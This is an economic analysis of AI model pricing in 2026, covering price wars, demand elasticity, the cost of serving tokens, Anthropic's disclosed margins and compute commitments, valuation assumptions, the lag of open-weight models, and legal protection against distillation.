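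Laboratories rarely changed the price of a model once it was on sale. In any week, 5.5 per cent of prices for open-weight models changed, compared with 1.8 per cent for closed models, which only their maker and its partners can run. Laboratories that sold closed models usually launched a new version at the old version's price, but in 2026 they began to launch them at much lower prices.

### The price war of 2026

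On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 for input and $30 for output, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna at $1 and $6. On 30 July it cut Luna's price by 80 per cent. Woolf, who compiled a timeline from the two companies' announcements, points out that Luna would have lost to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task without the cut.

Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 in June at an introductory price of $2 and $10, which was due to rise to $3 and $15 in September. In August it made the introductory price permanent. Later that month OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol to $4 and $20 for three months.

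On 22 September OpenAI and Anthropic both released cheaper models. OpenAI priced GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10, half the discounted price of its predecessor, and Anthropic priced Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, a fifth less than Opus 5. GPT-6 Sol performed poorly, so a week later OpenAI replaced it with GPT-6.1 Sol at the same price and halved the price of cached input.

The table gives the cost of the same coding session at each stage, assuming the same number of tokens each time. In practice, a better model might finish in fewer steps.

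| Model | Date | Input | Cached input | Output | Session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26 June | $1.00 | $0.10 | $6.00 | $1.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 July | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 | $0.39 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 | $9.80 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $2.81 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 | $9.30 |
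| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $5.62 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 | $18.60 |

Woolf thinks the two companies were reacting to each other, and the timing supports this. But lower costs also played a part. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 needed less computing than Opus 5 and that its price reflected this. If that explains the whole cut, Anthropic may have kept the same profit margin.

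Most of the customers that OpenAI gained with its discounts came from other laboratories. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compared usage before and during a discount period from 27 July to 14 August. Daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold and use of Terra, the discounted middle model, rose 5.6-fold, while use of Sol, which stayed at its list price, rose only 1.1-fold. If the Luna discount on OpenRouter was also 80 per cent, customers spent about 2.8 times as much on Luna as before. Luna was a month old and might have grown anyway, but it grew so much faster than Sol that price must have been the main reason. A laboratory can therefore gain a lot from a price cut even if the whole market hardly grows, which is what drives prices down in Bertrand's model.

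Google, by contrast, was raising its prices by the end of the year. According to its price page, as oaoage found on 29 November, the prices of Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon would double on 1 December, from $2 and $10 to $4 and $20. The prices of two of its cheaper Flash models were due to double on 1 January 2027, to $1.50 and $7.50. Argon's new price is the same as the September price of Opus 5.5, so Google may simply have been ending a period of unusually low prices. AI chips were also getting more expensive to rent. In November the monthly price of Nvidia's B200 rose by 10.9 per cent outside the biggest cloud companies, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026).

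### What the spending figures can tell

Until the summer, customers responded to cheaper AI by spending much more on it. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90 per cent since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Commentators called this the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

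Spending grew more slowly in the autumn. Ramp, which handles spending for businesses, recorded a 42 per cent rise in token spending in July but only 1.5 per cent over August and September together, according to 新浪财经's *Token支出增速出现停滞高盛警示AI投资逻辑生变用量持续增长但企业支出放缓 AI资本开支预期遭下调* (2026). The elasticity that OpenRouter calculates from its own sales fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026).

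The November figures fit this pattern. EconoTimes reported, without giving a source, that paid use of large models rose 79 per cent from October, while the average price per token fell 39 per cent and spending rose 8 per cent. Two days later it reported OpenRouter's own comparison of two four-week periods, in which use rose 39 per cent and spending barely grew. Taken at face value, both comparisons put elasticity close to 1. The first gives about 1.2, using the ratio of logarithms that is usual for changes this large, ln(1.79)/−ln(0.61).

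This would measure elasticity only if customers had been buying the same product at a lower price. Suppose that in October customers bought 20 million tokens of a strong model at $4 per million and 80 million tokens of a weak one at 50 cents per million. They spent $120, an average of $1.20 per million. In November they bought the same amounts of both, plus 79 million tokens of a new model at 12 cents per million. Usage rose by 79 per cent, the average price fell by 40 per cent and spending rose by 8 per cent, although no seller changed its price.

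*OpenRouter in November 2026* (overfeed.news, 2026) tracked the daily list prices of 374 paid models and found that 83 per cent did not change all month. There were 129 price cuts and 123 increases. Meanwhile, customers sent a lot of work to very cheap models. Tencent's Hy4 Flash, released on 16 November, cost about 7 cents per million input tokens and 28 cents per million output tokens (宋, *是美国的11.9倍！中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%*, 2026). In the last full week of November, Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 together handled half of all tokens on OpenRouter.

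Usage may also have risen for reasons other than price. Agents were getting better, so companies would have given them more work even at the same prices, and this makes elasticity look higher than it is. The improvement in agents is the most likely reason for the elasticity of 5.5 in the second quarter, which taken literally means that a 10 per cent price cut would raise usage by almost 80 per cent. OpenRouter's figures also leave out subscriptions and tokens that customers buy directly from the laboratories, which together are probably much larger than the sales it records.

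Demirer and colleagues had a better way of isolating the effect of price. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, and each sets its own price. Their preferred estimate compares daily changes in these prices with changes in each host's sales, which holds the quality of the model constant, and gives an elasticity just above 1. That is a little surprising, because customers can buy an identical model elsewhere, but many of them probably do not check prices every day. Some of a host's extra sales must come from other hosts, so the elasticity of the whole market over a few days is probably lower. Demirer and colleagues could not rule out that hosts sometimes change prices in response to demand, and their method is of little use for closed models, whose prices rarely change.

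Lisk (2026), at New York University's Stern business school, found an even lower average elasticity, 0.78, for groups of similar models in 27 weeks of OpenRouter data. If a laboratory faced an elasticity that low, Lerner's rule implies that it could increase its profit by raising its price. Perhaps laboratories keep prices low to win customers early, as Microsoft may have done with Windows. More likely, the estimate is too low for any single model, since it is hard to reconcile with a 13.8-fold rise in the use of Luna.

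### Which models show pricing power

Cheap models show very little pricing power. OpenAI's input price for Luna fell by 90 per cent in three months, and Chinese laboratories still charged less. Between 22 August and 19 November, 97 per cent of list price changes on OpenRouter were for open-weight models, according to overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026). Anyone with enough chips can sell open-weight models, and almost half of them changed price at least once, compared with 6 per cent of closed models.

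Mid-tier models lost pricing power over the summer. Sol's input price fell from $5 to $2 between June and September, even as the model improved. Google's planned increases may mean that prices in this tier had fallen too far, but they would still leave Gemini 4 Argon cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol was in June.

The strongest models provide the best evidence of pricing power. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI each charged $10 and $50 for theirs, the same as Anthropic had charged for Fable 5 in June. Customers who needed the best model apparently did not switch to one that cost a fiftieth as much. In November, closed models accounted for about a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter but nearly three quarters of the spending, so customers paid roughly eight times as much per token for them as for open-weight models.

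Pricing power does not last long for any one model. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and by the 29th it was selling GPT-6.1 Sol, which Woolf found about as good, for a fifth of the price. A lab can probably keep charging $50 for output only if it keeps releasing models that are clearly better than its own cheaper ones.

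## What it costs to serve a model and what the laboratories keep

A price of $50 per million tokens could be ten times what the tokens cost the laboratory or barely above it, so judging pricing power also requires knowing the laboratory's costs. Laboratories pay for computing to answer customers' requests, train the next model and run experiments. They also sign contracts for chips and data centres years in advance. This computing will go to customers or research when it arrives, so the contracts are not an additional cost. But the laboratory may owe the money even if its customers have left by then.

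### What sets the cost of a token

The cost of a token depends mostly on how many tokens a chip can produce in an hour. Suppose an eight-chip server rents for $24 an hour, including electricity. To produce each token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory. If the parameters take up 200 gigabytes and the chips together can read 64,000 gigabytes a second, the server can produce about 320 tokens a second for a single user. A million tokens then cost about $21.

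Laboratories reduce this cost by batching, or answering many users at once. Each time the chips read the parameters, they write one token for every user in the batch. Each user still adds some work, because the chips must also read a stored record of that user's conversation. The table assumes this record takes 2 gigabytes.

| Users in the batch | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
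|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 317 | 317 | $21.04 |
| 10 | 291 | 2,909 | $2.29 |
| 100 | 160 | 16,000 | $0.42 |
| 200 | 107 | 21,333 | $0.31 |

Larger batches make tokens cheaper but slower, which is probably one reason laboratories charge extra for fast modes. If the model were twice as large and nothing else changed, a million tokens in a batch of 100 would cost about 63 cents instead of 42. Real costs are higher because chips rarely reach their top reading speed.

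Utilisation is the share of time the chips spend doing useful work. The laboratory pays the same rent when the server is idle, so at 50 per cent utilisation the 42 cents becomes 83. Electricity matters much less. A server like this draws about 15 kilowatts with its cooling, which at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour costs $1.20 an hour, or 5 per cent of the rent.

The marginal cost of a token depends on whether the laboratory has spare capacity. If a server has 50 users and one more joins, the laboratory pays for little more than some extra electricity. If all its servers are full, it has to rent another one or take chips away from research.

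### Anthropic's first half of 2026

Outsiders had to guess at most of these costs until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed a prospectus for selling shares to the public (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The table takes the revenue, cost of revenue and research figures from *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) and the operating loss from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The other operating costs are the remainder calculated from those figures.

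| January to June 2026 | Billions of dollars | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 100 per cent |
| Cost of revenue | 2.4 | 15 per cent |
| Research and development | 9.7 | 60 per cent |
| Other operating costs | 4.9 | 30 per cent |
| Operating loss | 0.7 | 4 per cent |

Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion and a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion, a gross margin of about 85 per cent. After research spending, it had $4.2 billion left, or 26 cents of each dollar of revenue, and its other costs exceeded that amount.

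The $9.7 billion is probably Anthropic's entire research budget, including researchers' pay. Kahn describes all of it as computing and infrastructure for research, but that cannot be right. Figures in *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, imply that the company spent about $8.9 billion on all its computing in those six months, including computing that served customers. If nearly all the cost of revenue was computing, research used about $6.5 billion of that $8.9 billion.

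Research is a fixed cost, but Anthropic has to keep spending on it to sustain its revenue. More than 80 per cent of its third-quarter revenue came from models released in the previous six months, according to *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026). A record company can still earn money from a 30-year-old album. If Anthropic stopped training models, it might keep its 85 per cent margin for a few months while its revenue shrank rapidly.

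### How much the 85 per cent leaves out

Many customers buy Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep part of the price. If a customer pays $100 this way, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). For some sales through partners, OpenAI counts only the part it keeps, so the two companies' revenues are not strictly comparable.

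Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, reports that 47 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came through cloud marketplaces, which kept about 16 per cent of those sales. The share was still above 40 per cent in 2026. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, criticise Anthropic for not disclosing how much it pays each cloud company. If 40 per cent of first-half sales went through the marketplaces at the same 16 per cent fee, Anthropic paid them about $1 billion.

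Peterson says Anthropic recorded these fees as operating expenses, but the company's total for operating expenses includes its cost of revenue, so the fees could be inside or outside the cost of revenue. If they are outside it, the gross margin after deducting them was about 79 per cent. If they are inside it, the 85 per cent gross margin already accounts for them, and serving customers cost only about $1.4 billion.

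Similarly, a company can record the cost of serving free users as a cost of revenue or as marketing. If Claude's free users took $500 million of computing and Anthropic recorded it as marketing, moving it into the cost of revenue would lower the gross margin to about 82 per cent. A laboratory that serves customers during the day and runs experiments on the same chips at night also has to choose how to divide their cost between the two uses.

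These choices could not make the margin very small. Even if Anthropic had used all $8.9 billion of its computing to serve customers, it would have kept 45 per cent of its revenue before cloud fees. Under Lerner's rule, an 85 per cent margin implies an elasticity of about 1.2, and a 45 per cent margin implies one of about 2.2. Either would mean that Anthropic had considerable pricing power.

Earlier outside estimates put the gross margin at 40 to 50 per cent, and Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, treated the new figure as an answer to doubters of the business. But the earlier estimates may have been about right at the time. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was $1.16 billion, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, and its cost of revenue was about $1.0 billion, judging by the 135 per cent growth that Kahn reports.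 The gross margin was therefore only about 12 per cent, and a figure of 40 to 50 per cent later that year is plausible.

Anthropic's cost of supplying a dollar's worth of tokens fell from about 88 cents to 15 in a year. More efficient models, fuller servers and more reuse of cached text could all have contributed. Strauss and O'Reilly want laboratories to publish how many tokens they process and what each costs, as American oil companies must for barrels. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's tokens became cheaper to produce or its customers switched to more profitable tokens.

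### The third quarter

Anthropic added its third-quarter results in an amended prospectus on 2 November. The computing figures for the first two quarters are calculated from Sacra's totals and ratios.

| 2026, billions of dollars | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| All computing | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
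| Operating profit | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

Anthropic earned only about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in early 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). Sacra warns that this ratio is not a gross margin, because the computing bill includes research.

The company blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term commitments, at much higher prices than in its multi-year contracts. It also recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Excluding that charge and share-based pay, its operating margin was 15 per cent, down from 19 per cent in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

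Short-term computing was just over half of Anthropic's computing bill, and its price is a better guide to marginal cost than the average price. When a laboratory's servers are full, it serves extra customers with chips rented at today's prices, not with chips it booked 18 months ago. If new capacity costs twice as much as the average, a laboratory with a gross margin of 85 per cent earns a margin of 70 per cent on an extra token. The shortage of chips therefore reduces the laboratory's markup on new business even if its prices stay the same.

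Price cuts on new models and negotiated discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million, or about 3 per cent, between the second and third quarters. They probably hurt its profit less than the high price of short-term computing did. But Anthropic released its cheaper Opus model on 22 September, about a week before the quarter ended, so most of the effect of the autumn's price cuts will appear in the fourth quarter.

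### OpenAI

*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI's 2025 accounts were leaked to the journalist Ed Zitron and that the *Financial Times* verified them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, so it spent $2.60 for every dollar it took in. Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion that year and spent about $2.70 for every dollar. Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, received about 81 per cent of OpenAI's cost of revenue and close to half of its total spending.

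OpenAI reported revenue of about $2 billion a month in March 2026. Peterson cites a September *Financial Times* report that OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it would receive between 2026 and 2030. That averages about $56 billion a year, more than twice its annual revenue at the March rate. Investors still seemed willing to fund the shortfall, since by early October OpenAI was negotiating to raise $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

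OpenAI's margins may not have improved as much as Anthropic's did in 2026, because OpenAI has far more free users and cut its prices further during the summer.

### Gross margins at three kinds of company

The table compares Anthropic in the first half of 2026 with Spotify in the third quarter and with Adobe in its 2025 financial year. Adobe's figures are approximate.

| | Gross margin | Other operating costs, share of revenue | Operating margin |
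|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 85 per cent | 90 per cent | −4 per cent |
| Spotify | 33 per cent | 19 per cent | 14 per cent |
| Adobe | 89 per cent | 52 per cent | 37 per cent |

Spotify has the lowest gross margin of the three companies but makes a profit. It pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to rights holders, who spend some of it on making more music, so its gross margin already includes much of the fixed cost of its product. Adobe's gross margin excludes the cost of writing its programs, which is only about 18 per cent of its revenue, while Anthropic's excludes research that takes 60 per cent. If Anthropic paid a separate research company 60 per cent of its revenue for its models, as Spotify pays rights holders for songs, its gross margin would be about 26 per cent.

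### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

By 2 November Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About half is due before 2031 and the rest by 2045. Tully counts $630 billion in the seven largest contracts in the October filing, 70 per cent of it non-cancellable, so Anthropic has to pay that share whether or not it uses the capacity.

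Customers have promised Anthropic much less. Contracts in place on 30 September guaranteed it $13.8 billion of future revenue. About 80 per cent of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. The $895.4 billion of commitments runs for almost two decades, so comparing the two totals would be unfair, but Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

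Anthropic can pay these bills for a while without any growth. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion in the middle of the year.

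Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline, which pays for its planes whether or not passengers fill the seats. Anthropic typically books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it cannot cut most of its costs quickly if demand falls short. If its third-quarter revenue had been 20 per cent lower and all its costs had stayed the same, its operating loss would have been about $4.0 billion instead of $0.6 billion.

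Short-term computing capacity is expensive, but it gives Anthropic some protection against a fall in demand, because Anthropic can give it up. For example, its contracts with SpaceX have a 90-day notice period, according to *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity, which will improve its margins if demand keeps growing but make a fall in demand more dangerous. It has also offered customers discounts for multi-year contracts with minimum spending, which would move some of that risk to them.

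These commitments could also weaken pricing power across the industry. Once a laboratory owes the money for its chips, it loses less by selling tokens at any price above the cost of electricity than by leaving the chips idle. Bertrand's sellers are in the same position after they have paid their fixed costs. Chips were scarce in late 2026, so laboratories had little reason to cut prices that far, but they will have reason to if several of them turn out to have ordered too much capacity for 2028.

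### What the valuations assume

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $965 billion in May. Peterson worked backwards from these prices to find how much revenue each company would need in ten years to justify them. He solved this equation for R_T, revenue in the final year:

λP = Σ R₀(R_T/R₀)^(t/T) × m_t/(1 + r)^t + q × R_T × m_T × (1 + g)/[(r − g)(1 + r)^T]

P is the valuation and R₀ is current annual revenue, $24 billion for OpenAI and $47 billion for Anthropic. T is ten years, and the sum runs from t = 1 to T. The cash margin m_t is the share of revenue left in year t after operating costs, taxes and investment, and it rises in a straight line from −10 per cent to its mature level, m_T. The discount rate r is the annual return investors require, and g is growth after year ten, which Peterson sets at 2 per cent. λ and q are both 1 in the main cases. A lower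 λ means the business has to justify only part of the valuation, and a lower q reduces the value of cash that arrives after year ten.

In Peterson's reference case, the discount rate r is 15 per cent and the mature margin is 25 per cent. Anthropic's revenue has to reach $1,469 billion in year ten, which produces $367 billion of cash that year. Growing that cash by 2 per cent and dividing by 0.13 (r − g) gives $2,882 billion for everything after year ten. Dividing by 1.15^10, or about 4.05, gives $712 billion in today's terms. The first ten years add $253 billion, for a total of $965 billion.

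| Discount rate | Mature cash margin | OpenAI's revenue in year ten | Anthropic's revenue in year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 per cent | 25 per cent | $1,321 billion | $1,469 billion |
| 15 per cent | 40 per cent | $797 billion | $879 billion |
| 10 per cent | 25 per cent | $571 billion | $638 billion |
| 10 per cent | 40 per cent | $347 billion | $386 billion |

The last row requires more pricing power than the first, although it looks much easier to achieve. Suppose that research, selling and taxes together take 40 per cent of revenue. A laboratory would then need a gross margin of 65 per cent to reach a cash margin of 25 per cent, and a gross margin of 80 per cent to reach a cash margin of 40 per cent. If serving customers were its only marginal cost, Lerner's rule would put the elasticity of demand it faces at about 1.5 with the lower margin and 1.25 with the higher. Anthropic's gross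 margin is already high enough for both, but its research alone takes 60 per cent of revenue, so its revenue would have to grow much faster than its research budget to reach either cash margin.

The reference case depends more on finding new demand. If the price of a token halves every year for ten years, Anthropic has to sell about 32,000 times as many tokens to reach $1,469 billion in revenue, and about 8,400 times as many to reach $386 billion. If lower prices alone drove that growth, the elasticity of demand would have to be about 1.5 for the higher figure and 1.3 for the lower. At 1.2, close to the recent estimates from OpenRouter's sales, revenue would reach only about $190 billion. That is not a forecast, because better models should also bring in new customers and uses, but falling prices alone would probably not be enough to reach even $386 billion.

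Subscriptions would not bring in the required revenue either. Peterson calculates that 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business seats would earn OpenAI $52.8 billion a year. Nearly all the rest would have to come from selling tokens to businesses, which can compare prices more easily than consumers can.

Anthropic's recent cash flow makes its valuation look more reasonable. In the first half of 2026 its free cash flow was about $3.45 billion, or 21 per cent of revenue, while Peterson's path starts at −10 per cent. But that included much of the $1.1 billion it earned in interest. Cash flow was also higher because Anthropic paid employees partly in shares and spent only $482 million on equipment, before most of its large chip leases began. Peterson's assumption is probably too pessimistic for the first year or two, but Anthropic's equipment spending will rise.

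About three quarters of the calculated value comes from cash that arrives after year ten. If that cash is worth only half as much, the required revenue rises by about 63 per cent. Investors who justify these valuations by token sales alone are therefore assuming that laboratories will still charge well above cost after 2036. Kedrosky expects the premium for the newest models to fall sharply as models become more alike.

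Peterson suggests that investors may also be counting on other income, such as royalties on drugs that AI helps discover or shares in companies that use AI to do work for clients. Consulting would contribute little at its present size. Accenture, one of the largest consulting firms, generated $10.9 billion of cash in its 2025 financial year, about 3 per cent of what each laboratory would need in year ten of the reference case.

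## Cheaper substitutes, copied models and customers' freedom to leave

To justify their 2026 valuations, the laboratories would have to earn most of the necessary revenue from businesses that pay by the token. Many of these customers could pay less today by switching to an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They stay with an expensive model if the cheaper one does their work worse, or if switching would cost more than it saves.

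### How far open-weight models trail

By one measure, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the closed frontier in December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on an Artificial Analysis index and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the measured gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

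Other tests give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag on its general index at four months since January 2026. Barry found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so public scores probably overstate how good open-weight models are.

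The lag limits how long a laboratory can sell a model before an equally capable one is available for anyone to host. If a model costs $1 billion to train and an open-weight equal appears after three months, the laboratory has to earn about $333 million a month above marginal cost to recover the training cost in that time. With an eight-month lead, it needs $125 million a month.

### Ninety per cent cheaper and still a minority

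In 2025, customers mostly chose closed models over much cheaper open-weight ones. Demirer and colleagues compared the input prices of 152 models in December 2025 and found that open-weight models cost 87 per cent less than closed models with the same benchmark score. Yet the open-weight share of tokens on OpenRouter was about 25 per cent in both January and December. It reached 45 per cent in August, although the paper's introduction describes the share as consistently below 30 per cent.

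Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may miss differences in quality that customers notice, or that customers may value open-weight models less because of weaker brands, privacy worries or poorer support. Either factor can easily outweigh a 90 per cent discount when tokens are a small part of the cost of a job. Suppose a company wants to summarise 10,000 invoices, using 2,000 tokens for each. A closed model at $1 per million tokens would cost $20 and an open-weight one $2. If the cheaper model makes ten more mistakes, and a clerk spends a few minutes fixing each, the company loses money by switching.

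This calculation changed in 2026 as agents began using far more tokens and open-weight models got better at agents' work. The open-weight share on OpenRouter rose from 31 per cent in the week of 1 December 2025 to 78 per cent in the week of 23 November 2026. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reports a 56 per cent share in August on a similar service run by Vercel. Chinese models alone handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

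Closed models' share of tokens fell, but their sales grew. Spending on OpenRouter grew 8.4-fold between early January and late November, and closed models still received nearly three quarters of it in November. Even if they had received all of it in January, their sales would have grown about sixfold. Most of the new open-weight use was probably for work that nobody would have paid closed-model prices to do.

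OpenRouter's customers are not typical. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls all the available measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". He reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day on customers' customized models alone. OpenRouter as a whole averaged about 36 trillion a day in late November. Open-weight models may therefore have a larger share of the market than OpenRouter's figures suggest, though counting the laboratories' direct sales would reduce that share.

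By then, the 90 per cent discount had disappeared at the top of the open-weight range. Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $2 for input and $10 for output (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), the same as GPT-6.1 Sol and a fifth of the price of Fable 5.1. Moonshot seems to have based its price on those of similar closed models rather than on its own costs. It has less control over that price now that other companies can host the model.

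### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also catch up by distilling a stronger model. It sends that model a large number of questions, stores the answers, and adjusts its own model's parameters until the cheaper model produces similar answers. Laboratories routinely distill their own models to make smaller ones.

Distilling somebody else's model loosely resembles unlicensed copying of music, because the copier avoids much of the fixed cost and can undercut the company that paid it. But a pirated song is identical to the original and takes seconds to make, while a distilled model is an imitation that is usually worse. Its maker still needs a model to start from and chips to train it, and must then pay for inference. Labs also make imitation harder by hiding most of the reasoning their models write before an answer.

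In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, of which MiniMax accounted for over 13 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Earlier that month, OpenAI had told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to copy American models and that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

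The Chinese government rejected American accusations of this kind as groundless. In 2025, DeepSeek had denied training its R1 model on answers copied from OpenAI, though it acknowledged that the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Critics replied that Anthropic was in no position to complain, since it had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

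Anthropic's self-reported figures show that copying is cheap. If the answers averaged 2,000 tokens, 16 million of them at $25 per million tokens would have cost about $800,000. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have cost $7,500. So few exchanges could hardly explain a frontier-class model, though a small set of well-chosen examples can help in the last stages of training. The figures measure how much the companies asked Claude, not how much their models improved as a result. Distillation probably shortens the lag of some open-weight models, but nobody outside the companies can say by how many weeks.

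### Which rights a laboratory has

The owner of a song can sue anyone who copies it, including people who never agreed to any terms, but an AI laboratory has no single right like that over its model.

Trade secret law protects the parameters while they stay on the laboratory's servers, and it would apply if an employee sold them or a hacker took them. It gives much less protection against someone who learns from the model's answers, because American law generally allows people to reverse-engineer a product they obtained lawfully. Collecting those answers through thousands of fake accounts might be treated differently. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court held that using a bot to collect a huge number of insurance quotes could be misappropriation, even though anyone could get a single quote for free.

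Laboratories also rely on contracts. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models. ProCD's licence similarly restricted the use of its telephone listings, and the appeals court enforced it against a customer who had resold them. But a contract binds only the people who accept it, so if a customer posts Claude's answers online, Anthropic's terms don't bind a developer who merely finds them there. In 2024, a federal court in California also dismissed X's claims against a company that had collected public posts from its site, partly because X was trying to control copying of material whose copyright belonged to its users. And an American judgment is hard to enforce against a company with no assets in the United States.

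Copyright currently adds little to AI laboratories' pricing power. American courts require a human author, so an answer that a model writes alone probably has no copyright, and the laboratories' terms usually give the customer any rights in the output. It is unsettled whether a model's parameters qualify for copyright, because people choose the training data and the design but an automatic process sets the numbers.

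AI labs depend mostly on practical measures, such as closing suspicious accounts, which can slow the copying of their models. A publisher, by contrast, can go to court and have a pirated edition withdrawn.

### Would a licence win the copiers back?

Streaming drew listeners away from piracy, and each one who subscribed added to the record companies' revenue. Companies that distil AI models, however, compete with the developers of those models, which makes a licence to distil much harder to price.

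In the example of two software sellers from Bertrand's model, marginal cost is $1 and 500 million people will each pay up to $10. A single seller would earn $4.5 billion before its fixed cost. If it licensed its program to a copier that could sell it freely, competition would drive the price to $1 and neither would earn anything. No one-off fee would suit both, because the seller would lose $4.5 billion and the copier would gain nothing. A royalty of $9 per customer would solve this, because the copier would lose money by charging less than $10. Record companies get a similar result from minimum payments per subscriber. They can insist on those payments because a streaming service without a licence is illegal, whereas a company copying an AI laboratory's model may already have the answers it needs from that model.

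Laboratories could more easily win back the copiers' customers. GPT-6 Luna, at 10 cents for input, gives people a lawful and convenient alternative to a cheap imitation of Astra. In 2024 OpenAI also began letting customers train its smaller models on the outputs of its larger ones, as long as the resulting models stayed on OpenAI's service. Neither measure helps in countries where a laboratory does not sell its models. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so a Chinese company that wants something like it has to use a domestic model or break Anthropic's rules.

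### Where users went when a new model appeared

Models that customers regard as interchangeable should lose users as soon as a better or cheaper one comes out. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, tested this by examining what happened to rival models around three releases, using daily usage data for 249 models on OpenRouter between January and April 2025.

Most users of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from the previous Sonnet, while use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama did not visibly change. Use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew quickly, apparently with few users coming from other models. Use of all three new models stabilized within a few weeks.

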